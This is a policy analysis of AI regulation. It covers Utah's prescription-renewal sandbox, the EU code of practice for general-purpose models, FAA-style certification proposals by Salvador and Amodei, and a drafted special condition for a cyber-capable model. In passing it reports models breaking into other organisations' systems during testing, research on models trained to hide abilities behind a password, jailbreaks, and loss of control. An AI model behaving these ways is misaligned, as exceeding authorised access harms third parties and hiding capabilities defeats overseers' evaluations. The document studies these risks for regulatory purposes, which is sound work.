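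The office has since begun presenting proposals to a working group of the medical board, and its newer agreements are stricter. Nolla Health, whose AI may diagnose and treat mild acne, must have two physicians approve every prescription at first. It can apply for lighter review only after the physicians agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed none of its mandatory stops. Doctronic's 91% would not have met that standard, though the tasks differ. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October 2026 on three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

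Doctronic's first 12 months end in late October 2026, and the office would have to make a new decision to extend them. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), both federal and state law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### Sandboxes in Europe and a federal proposal

Utah's programme is a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires every member state to have at least one for AI. The Act set a deadline of August 2, 2026, which EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone. Spain set up a sandbox by decree in 2023. In an EU sandbox, a company and a regulator agree on a plan for developing and testing a system, usually before it goes on the market. A company that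 follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines, but it remains liable for damage. EU sandboxes are mainly meant to help companies comply with the law, whereas Utah can set a rule aside.

In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would apply an approach like Utah's to federal rules. Companies could request waivers or modifications of federal regulations through the White House science office. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could bring the total to ten, more than three times Utah's maximum. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and does not appear to have become law.

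### One use of a model

The Doctronic agreement covers prescription renewals and excludes every other service on the company's website, including the health chatbot that had already handled more than 14 million conversations. This narrow scope makes the agreement workable because the state can list the eligible drugs, define when the system must stop, and count how often physicians disagree with it.

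The agreement does not identify the AI models behind the system, and it does not require Doctronic to repeat phase 1 after changing one. The proposal anticipates that clinical outcomes will feed back into training. Mello warned of this "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah could require something like the FDA's change control plans. Its monthly reports might also show the system agreeing with physicians less often, but only while physicians still review enough cases to detect the change.

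An agreement also does not restrict the underlying model's uses elsewhere, such as drafting legal advice or writing computer code for other customers. The model's developer does not have to be a party, since the state signs with the company that wants relief from a particular rule.

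## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike Utah, the European Union regulates the developers of AI models directly. The EU AI Act sets duties for companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and heavier duties for the developers of the most capable ones. The Act states these duties in a few sentences, so the EU consulted nearly 1,000 participants to work out the details and published the resulting code of practice in July 2025. The consultation was probably the largest so far on detailed safety rules for general-purpose models.

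### Broad duties and no standards

Article 53 of the Act applies to nearly all developers of general-purpose models, whom the Act calls providers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train them.

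Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces the article, which has four duties. The provider must:

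- evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure

The first duty refers to standardised protocols that did not exist when these duties began to apply on August 2, 2025. EU law often states broad requirements and lets companies show compliance by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. There were no such standards for general-purpose AI yet, and the experts who drafted the code called it a bridge until standards arrived.

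Article 56 requires the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. Signing one is voluntary. *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, stresses that the code creates no new legal obligations. In aviation terms, the Act sets the requirements and the code is an accepted means of compliance, though a provider may use another. EASA's rules for air taxis had the same structure.

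### Three drafts and sixty days of comments

In July 2024, the AI Office invited applications to take part in drafting the code, and it opened the process with an online meeting on September 30. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the participants included model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. They joined four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance.

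Independent experts, appointed by the AI Office to chair the groups, wrote the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs state in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome. By contrast, staff at the FAA, EASA and the FDA write their agencies' rules.

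| Version | Published | Written comments due | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | November 28, 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | January 15, 2025 | 27 days |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | March 30, 2025 | 19 days |
| Final text | July 10, 2025 | | |

The participants had 60 days in total to comment, and the longest round ran over Christmas. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They also took spoken comments and ran polls in the working groups. EASA held only one round of comments on air taxis. But the AI Office accepted comments only from registered participants and observers, not from the public.

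The chairs had planned to write key performance indicators, concrete measures of whether a provider was meeting each commitment. In the first draft, they argued that providers should have as clear an understanding as possible of how to comply. The second draft included some preliminary examples. The third had none, and the chairs warned in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the final version would not have any. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) described the change as a shift from prescriptive rules to results, which gave providers more room to choose their methods.

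The final safety and security chapter has 10 commitments, down from 16 in the third draft. The chairs made these last changes over more than three months, the longest gap between versions, without publishing another draft. The code was due in May but came out late, only 23 days before the duties began to apply.

The changes between versions are easier to see than the reasons for them. Unlike EASA's published answers on air taxis, the Commission's announcements of the second and third drafts describe the feedback only in general terms, such as the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility. They do not link any change to a commenter.

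### Which risks count

The list of systemic risks changed at every stage of drafting. In the first draft, Oliver and colleagues listed six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control over autonomous models; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. They also asked participants which risks to add.

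The second draft split the list into a main group of risks and a group of "additional risks for consideration". Critics objected that this made serious concerns such as large-scale discrimination optional and conflicted with the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The final chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, lists four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research became part of loss of control. Critics had wanted discrimination back on the main list, but it is only an example that providers must consider when they look for further systemic risks.

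Every signatory must assess the four specified risks and define measurable levels of capability for each. The provider decides whether any other risk is systemic, and one test is whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate, so a provider could easily conclude that discrimination fails this test.

The legal argument for the shorter list is decent, since the Act ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems deal more directly with uses such as hiring, but the EU has postponed most of those rules to December 2027. The Commission also seems to read the duty more broadly than the chairs did. When enforcement began, it said the most advanced providers must address threats to fundamental rights as well as the four specified risks.

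### Testing by outsiders

The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not provide for such external audits. The chairs also had doubts, and asked participants when outside testing would be counterproductive and who would count as an appropriate evaluator in such an immature industry.

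The third draft narrowed the requirement, according to LexisNexis. The final version of the chapter requires outside evaluation before release, with two exceptions. A provider may skip it if the model is as safe as one that the provider can already treat as safe. It may also release the model without outside evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint one. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

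The second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do this work, but it could be abused, because a provider that offers evaluators little time or access will find fewer of them willing. The code requires "adequate" access, information and time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but it leaves much of the meaning of "adequate" to be settled in practice. A provider that uses no outside evaluator must also justify this in its report to the AI Office.

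The final text is more specific than the first draft about testing after release. A provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and, where one exists, to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This partly provides the independent advice the NTSB recommended after the 787 battery failures, but the provider chooses the evaluators.

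### The providers' separate workshops

Model providers took part in the working groups like everyone else, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round. The first was on October 23, 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. In March 2025, after the last round of comments had begun, the chairs said they planned to invite civil society and downstream companies to workshops as well, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

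The Commission's justification was that the code is mainly addressed to providers, and it promised to share the minutes of the workshops with all participants. This answer is partly fair, because signing the code is voluntary, so it would have achieved little if every provider had rejected it, and providers know the most about how their models work. The process was also far more open than the FAA's negotiations with an applicant. However, reading the minutes afterwards is a poor substitute for taking part in the workshops.

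Several later changes suited the providers. The first draft required them to publish their safety frameworks and reports, with redactions. The final chapter requires only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Under the first draft, providers would have had to send each report to the AI Office before the decision it concerned. They may now send it on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they supply an interim report. These changes do not prove that the workshops gave providers more influence, because the chairs could have accepted the same arguments if providers had made them in writing.

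Some industry lawyers still found the code burdensome. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* warned that the code's detailed guidelines for compliance and audit structures might conflict with companies' existing practices, while leaving open questions such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, judged the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies, but added that this "doesn't mean all is well".

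### Who signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta was the most prominent developer missing from the list, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the largest Chinese developers, were also absent.

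The safety chapter applies to only some of the signatories. When the chairs drafted it, they assumed it would cover between 5 and 15 providers.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) describes practical advantages of signing. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code, and it has promised not to treat them as breaking their commitments merely because they did not implement all of them immediately. A company that does not sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and access to its models. So although the code is voluntary and signatories may withdraw at any time, it also serves as a benchmark for companies that rejected it.

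### Where the tailoring happens

All signatories follow one text, but each writes two documents of its own. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models. The Model Report applies this to a particular model, although one report may cover several closely related models. The main steps are as follows:

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks and describes how each could lead to harm.
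2. For each specified risk, it defines tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also explains what safeguards each tier requires.
3. It tests the model, using techniques that bring out its full abilities, and checks whether the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes in the tests. If the risk is not acceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced it.
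5. It reports its reasons to the AI Office.

A provider might, for example, set two tiers for cyber offence. A tier 1 model can help a beginner exploit known weaknesses, and a tier 2 model can find and exploit new weaknesses in well-defended systems without help. If tests place a new model in tier 1, the provider needs the safeguards for that tier and must estimate when it will have a tier 2 model. Another provider could define its tiers differently, as long as it can justify them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on the code to write a template for a hypothetical developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

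The Model Report is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must also include the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each evaluation. A requirement to write down what would undermine the safety argument might have exposed the weak assumption behind the approval of the 787's battery.

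The exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" resembles the FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices. The provider compares the new model with a reference model, using simple benchmarks and what it knows about both models' behaviour and safeguards. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but a model that was on the market before the chapter came out can also qualify if there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception saves work, but it allows an older model to serve as the reference without ever having met the code's standards.

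The code sets specific deadlines and security requirements but gives no number for acceptable risk. A provider must send an initial report within 2 days if its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider's security must at least withstand attackers comparable to 10 experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million.

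The provider decides how much risk from the model is acceptable, and the AI Office judges the reasoning afterwards. The AI Office receives the complete framework and report, normally without redactions, but the provider can release the model without its approval. By contrast, aircraft and new medical devices need a regulator's approval first. The earlier case most like the code is US road vehicles, which manufacturers certify themselves.

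The AI Office can work this way with very different models because it does not have to list their uses, as Utah does. The nearly 1,000 participants commented on the shared text, but the most important risk levels are in company documents that the public may see only in summary.

### Keeping the code current

Many of the commitments refer to the "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond accepted best practice. A provider must therefore adopt better evaluation methods as they appear, even if the code has not been amended. This avoids tying providers to a method that soon becomes obsolete, but it leaves room for disagreement about what the state of the art is.

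The companies' own documents change more often than the code. A provider must review its framework at least every 12 months and generally update the report on its most capable models every six months. If it deliberately changes a model enough to undermine the earlier safety justification, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. Doctronic's agreement with Utah has no equivalent requirement.

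The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. In their statement on the final text, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. All three had successors within a year. The chairs wanted regular reviews and, in rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. However, the Commission invites signatories to sign each new version, so a company could decline a stricter one.

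The AI Office can issue guidance much faster. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the commitment about who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It contains a legal analysis, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a checklist. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce to help signatories apply the code consistently. As with the FAA's cybersecurity conditions, much of the detail will probably develop outside the text that the public commented on.

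The chairs worried more about the AI Office than about the text. They had written the chapter for a handful of companies, but they said estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. They also wanted a unit to follow developments at the frontier, because this was then "nobody's job".

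### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. For models that were on the market before the duties took effect, enforcement begins on August 2, 2027, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office can demand documents, test models and order corrections. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

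The public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with a provider can report anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The chairs had recommended this whistleblower channel. A panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

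The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, described the supervision before August as very cooperative.

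In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. So far, the office appears to have used its enforcement powers only to request information.

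Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Commission has a reasonable case that it does, since Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its release. Both companies also signed the safety chapter, which commits them to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But the heavier duties apply to providers of models on the EU market, and it is less clear how they apply to a version that a company is still testing.

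## A proposal to certify frontier AI models like aircraft

Under the European code, a provider reports to the regulator but does not need its permission to release a model. Some people want the United States to go further and copy the FAA, so that a developer could release a frontier model only after a regulator had approved it. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is probably the most detailed plan for this. It adapts each stage of the FAA's type certification to AI, including the certification basis and special conditions. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls for regulation on the same pattern in a shorter essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026).

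### From the compute report to the deployment card

Salvador uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the evidence of experiments. He imagines a new agency, the Federal AI Administration, inside the Department of Energy. The agency would approve the model itself, not the products that other companies build on it. The developer would need the agency's agreement to move from each phase to the next:

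| Phase | What the developer does | What it needs to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Discusses the project informally and reports how much computation it plans to use | Nothing more if the model is below the threshold, otherwise entry into the process |
| Before training | Describes the model, its expected abilities, and the safety and security measures | A training authorisation |
| Training | Trains the model while agreeing on the requirements and the tests | A certification basis, a test plan and a finished model |
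| Compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the results meet the requirements | A deployment card and instructions for continued safety |
| After release | Retests the model, reports incidents and admits inspectors | Continued compliance, since the agency can suspend or revoke the approval |

The full process would apply to any model that its developer plans to train with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The agency could also include a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design. The threshold came from a 2023 executive order, and no known model had reached it when Salvador wrote. It is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

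To get the training authorisation, the developer must predict the model's abilities at several checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training. If the developer overestimates these abilities, it has to pay for security it does not need, and if it underestimates them, the agency may pause the training. For example, a board of agency officials and independent experts could stop the run if the model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through and was still improving quickly.

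Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, do not need the FAA's permission to build a prototype. Salvador wants control this early mainly because a trained model is in effect one computer file, which a foreign government could steal before its release.

Training a frontier model usually takes several months, and the agency and the developer would use that time to write the certification basis. General requirements would come from federal regulations, as they do for aircraft, and special conditions would cover whatever was new. Each requirement should be specific and have a test that can show whether the model meets it, and together they should be enough to justify release. In Salvador's example, if evaluators discovered during training that a model would be able to navigate the internet unaided, the agency might add a special condition that the model must reliably obey robots.txt files, in which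 website owners say which pages automated programs may visit. The developer would then have to design new experiments to show that the model does so. Salvador expects early versions of the certification basis to lean towards broad principles, because regulators would have little experience.

In the compliance phase, the agency would have full access to the model. It would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without announcing which ones, and could add its own tests. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could change the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or narrow the planned release so that the requirement no longer applied, which would often be cheaper. The deployment card would list the conditions under which the developer may offer the model, and any other deployment would be illegal.

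Approval would not need regular renewal, but the developer and the agency would retest the model periodically, using the latest techniques for bringing out its abilities. A developer that retrained a released model to fix a safety problem would have to notify the agency, but could keep the model in service while repeating some of the tests.

The main argument for the scheme is the FAA's safety record. Salvador wrote in 2024 that US commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, and it predates the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67. The record is still very good, but it followed decades of crashes, from which the FAA learned much of what it requires.

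### The problems that could sink it

Salvador grades twelve possible problems by how far they threaten the scheme. He considers some of them shallow. Training a large model in secret, for instance, would be difficult because few data centres can do it. He calls five of the problems "deep", meaning that approval regulation would need a lot more work on them to succeed:

1. A developer could deploy a model without approval. It might get one model approved and release another, or use an unapproved model inside the company. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to hide its abilities from anyone who does not enter a password. Salvador compares this with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. A Volkswagen employee exposed the scheme, so he wants protection and rewards for whistleblowers.
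2. The requirements may be incomplete. Regulators would have to list harms that nobody has yet seen, and failures can combine in ways that no single requirement covers.
3. The tests may be unreliable. Developers and researchers do not have a dependable way to link the results of experiments to each requirement.
4. The computation threshold goes out of date. Better algorithms and cheaper chips let developers reach the same abilities for less. Salvador cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities expected at the threshold would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. A fixed threshold would then miss some dangerous models and catch many harmless ones.
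5. Approval takes time and money, which could slow US developers while their foreign competitors carry on.

The list is candid for a proposal, since the second and third problems concern the core of the method, which is to specify what a safe product must do and show that the product does it. The first problem has become more concrete since 2024. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing in summer 2026. This supports his argument for regulating before and during training.

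### Amodei's version and the replies

Until recently, Anthropic supported laws that only require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have targeted the wrong things. He thinks this changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws showed that frontier models could threaten critical infrastructure and national security. He now compares AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly.

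His proposal would require a qualified third party to test models above a computation threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or deter deployment if it found the risk in any of these areas unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

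Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial test would help as the computation threshold ages, since small companies would stay exempt however cheap computation became. It would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that a model could be blocked if it posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and that fines would depend on the developer's global revenue.

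Amodei cites the FAA, but his plan differs from type certification. It requires no approval before training. An aircraft manufacturer may not sell an airplane until it has shown that the design meets every requirement, whereas Amodei would let the government stop a model that an assessment had shown to be too risky. This seems to put more of the burden of proof on the regulator, which matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Salvador also argues against private regulators. He doubts that a few projects a year could sustain competition among them and considers the models too valuable to share with small firms.

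Early responses focused mostly on how far the proposal went. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) called it far more aggressive than most people had suggested. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that it went well beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Axios also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The exemption for smaller companies weakens the first accusation, since the rules would mainly bind Anthropic and its largest rivals. But the rules would start to apply to a growing company just as it began to compete seriously.

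OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) calls Anthropic's a "sharply different answer" because the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. Recent state bills suggest that a power to block would be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers US state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

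### A special condition for GPT-6 Astra

Drafting a special condition for a frontier AI model is a good way to test whether the method works for AI. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the company said that only a small group would get access to the model's full cyber abilities.

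The FAA opened its 2007 notice on the 787's batteries by finding that the airplane would have "novel or unusual design features". It then stated which existing rule the special conditions replaced, listed the conditions, and closed with a note that the old rule still applied to any other kind of battery. A special condition for Astra in the same form might read:

> GPT-6 Astra will have a novel or unusual feature compared with the models that the general requirements envisaged. It can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended computer systems without human help. The general requirements do not contain adequate safety standards for this feature, so the following special conditions form part of the certification basis for GPT-6 Astra.
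>
> 1. The model must not materially assist an attack on a computer system without the owner's permission. This applies during any foreseeable use, and during any safeguard failure that OpenAI has not shown to be extremely remote.
> 2. The design must prevent attacks that no user has requested.
> 3. The safeguards must withstand skilled attackers who know how they work.
> 4. OpenAI may offer a version without the cyber safeguards only to organisations whose identity and purpose it has verified.
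> 5. An automatic system must monitor use and cut off any account that attempts a prohibited attack. If the monitoring fails, access under condition 4 must stop.
> 6. OpenAI must protect every copy of the model from theft, including copies in training and testing.
> 7. OpenAI must repeat the tests for conditions 1 to 3 whenever it changes the model, its safeguards or the tools that the model can use.
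>
> These conditions apply only to the model's ability to attack computer systems. The general requirements still apply to everything else.

Conditions 1, 2, 5 and 7 follow the battery conditions on charging, thermal runaway, automatic disconnection and maintenance. The text is easy enough to write, but it refers to general requirements that do not exist. The FAA could apply its battery conditions "in lieu of" four paragraphs of an existing regulation and rely on the rest of the code for the rest of the airplane. The United States has no federal safety code for frontier models, so somebody would have to write one before this special condition could fill a gap in it.

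Condition 1 also borrows the term "extremely remote", which means less than once in 10 million flight hours. If the regulator redefined it as one harmful answer in 10 million requests, a service handling 100 million requests a day could give ten harmful answers a day and still comply. The developer could test this more easily than an aircraft manufacturer could, because about 30 million simulated requests without a failure would show compliance with 95% confidence. But the calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. Unlike a battery cell, an attacker searches for failures, trying requests until one works and perhaps sharing it with others. Condition 3 is meant to address this but sets no numerical limit.

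Condition 2 has the same weakness as the battery condition it copies. It allows no exceptions, and no test could prove that a model would never start an attack. The agency and OpenAI would have to agree privately on what counted as enough evidence, as the FAA and Boeing did on thermal runaway.

### Five things that aviation supplies

The FAA's procedure works partly because aviation already has a baseline level of safety, new features that engineers can identify, designs that stay fixed, tests that both sides accept, and a known use. The draft for Astra meets most of these conditions less well.

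There is no conventional version of Astra to serve as a baseline. The regulator could compare Astra with OpenAI's previous model, with what a skilled attacker can do using ordinary tools, or with not releasing the model at all. These comparisons could give very different answers. Comparing it with the previous model is the most practical choice, but no regulator has approved that model either, and small increases in risk from one model to the next could add up.

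A defender could answer that aviation regulators have set safety standards without a conventional product as a baseline. EASA set its own safety target for air taxis after comparing them with cars, buses and airliners. Salvador suggests that once risk is below a clearly unacceptable level, a regulator could require developers to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. He is not sure that precise numbers are necessary. This is a reasonable start, but EASA could count deaths per passenger-kilometre, and he accepts that frontier AI has not produced comparable data. The choice of baseline for Astra would therefore depend much more on how much risk the government would accept than on engineering.

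Astra's novel feature is easier to identify. Its ability to attack computers is spread throughout the model and overlaps with its ability to repair them, so an inspector cannot point to it as they could to a battery. Still, testers can measure the ability, and OpenAI's own rating identifies it. The legal test would also keep working after other models had caught up, because the FAA treats a feature as novel for as long as its standards do not cover it. However, the developer defines the rating levels, so another company might rate the same ability lower. A regulator could fix this by writing a common definition and doing its own tests. An ability that nobody thought to test for is a harder problem. The predictions that Salvador requires at each checkpoint might show that a model is improving faster than expected, but not what it has learned to do.

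In one respect, a developer can freeze a model more completely than a manufacturer can freeze an airplane, because copies of a model can be identical down to the last digit, while airplanes of the same type differ slightly and wear out. The regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the approved file and check that the developer is running that file. But what the model can do also depends on the software around it. A new way of writing prompts or a new set of tools can make every existing model more capable without changing any of them. The seventh condition covers tools that OpenAI adds, but not tools that its customers build.

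Freezing a model also conflicts with keeping it safe, because developers regularly retrain released models after users find new ways around the safeguards. Requiring full approval for each repair would leave the weakness open for longer, so Salvador lets the developer make such repairs while it retests. The FDA's pre-approved changes are another possible answer, but the FDA expects them to be few and predictable, which emergency repairs are not.

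Frontier AI mostly lacks accepted tests, and an episode in June 2026 shows what can happen without them. According to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), a US government directive effectively forced Anthropic to disable two models, including Claude Fable 5, for all customers worldwide. The government cited a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The two sides then began working on a common technical framework for evaluating jailbreaks. On June 26 the models were still offline. In aircraft certification, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on a test before the manufacturer runs it, whereas here the government acted on a result before the two sides began discussing how to judge one.

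Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) acknowledges that the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "is young". The FAA does not always start with an accepted test either, and uses issue papers to agree on one with the applicant. There was still no standard way to trigger thermal runaway in 2014, years after the 787 had entered service. Defenders of the proposal could cite this as a precedent, but it should make regulators more cautious, because the 787's tests missed the failure that grounded it. Cyber attacks are probably one of the easier risks to test, because an attack on a test network either succeeds or fails. Testing how far a model would help someone build a biological weapon is much harder, since nobody can safely try out the result.

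Astra also has no single known use. The FDA could judge IDx-DR because it had one job, but customers use a general-purpose model for whatever they like. Salvador's answer is the deployment card, which would specify where and how the developer may offer the model. He proposes different requirements for different settings, such as public release or use by a company's own staff. The regulator would also not need to predict every use of Astra, because a special condition deals with one feature.

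This answer is partly convincing, because it lets the regulator treat a verified security company differently from an anonymous user. But a request to find the flaws in a piece of software looks the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief, so checking identities can only reduce the risk. Nobody could enforce a card once a developer had published the model file for anyone to download, so the regulator would probably have to prohibit that kind of release for a model at this level.

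### 164 days and 60 days

The FAA published its proposed conditions for the 787's batteries on April 30, 2007, and the final text 164 days later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, 60 days later. If a regulator had published a proposed condition for Opus 5 on its release date and kept to the pace of the 787, the dates would have been:

| Step | Day | Date |
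|---|---|---|
| Proposal, and release of Opus 5 | 0 | July 24, 2026 |
| End of the 45-day comment period | 45 | September 7, 2026 |
| Release of Opus 5.5 | 60 | September 22, 2026 |
| Publication of the final text | 164 | January 4, 2027 |
| Conditions take effect | 197 | February 6, 2027 |

The final text would have come out more than three months after the model's successor. Public comment would have taken less than half of the time. After comments on the 787 closed, the FAA took another 119 days to answer four points from one commenter and publish the text as proposed. Nearly 1,000 participants helped to draft the European code. A frontier model would attract far more comments than the 787 did, and a regulator would have to answer many of them while the model was changing.

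The comparison is unfair to the FAA in one way, because the conditions did not delay airplanes. The FAA wrote the conditions for the 787 while Boeing was still developing it, and approved the airplane nearly four years after finalizing them. Salvador would similarly have the agency write the certification basis during training, so that little extra time would be needed at the end. A 164-day procedure would just about fit within a training run of five or six months if the agency published its proposal on the first day.

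It probably could not. A special condition deals with something new, and in his scheme the agency learns what is new from tests during training. The 164 days also leave out the preparation. Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries, and the final conditions came out 37 months later. For an AI model, the regulator and the developer would have to do the equivalent work within one training run.

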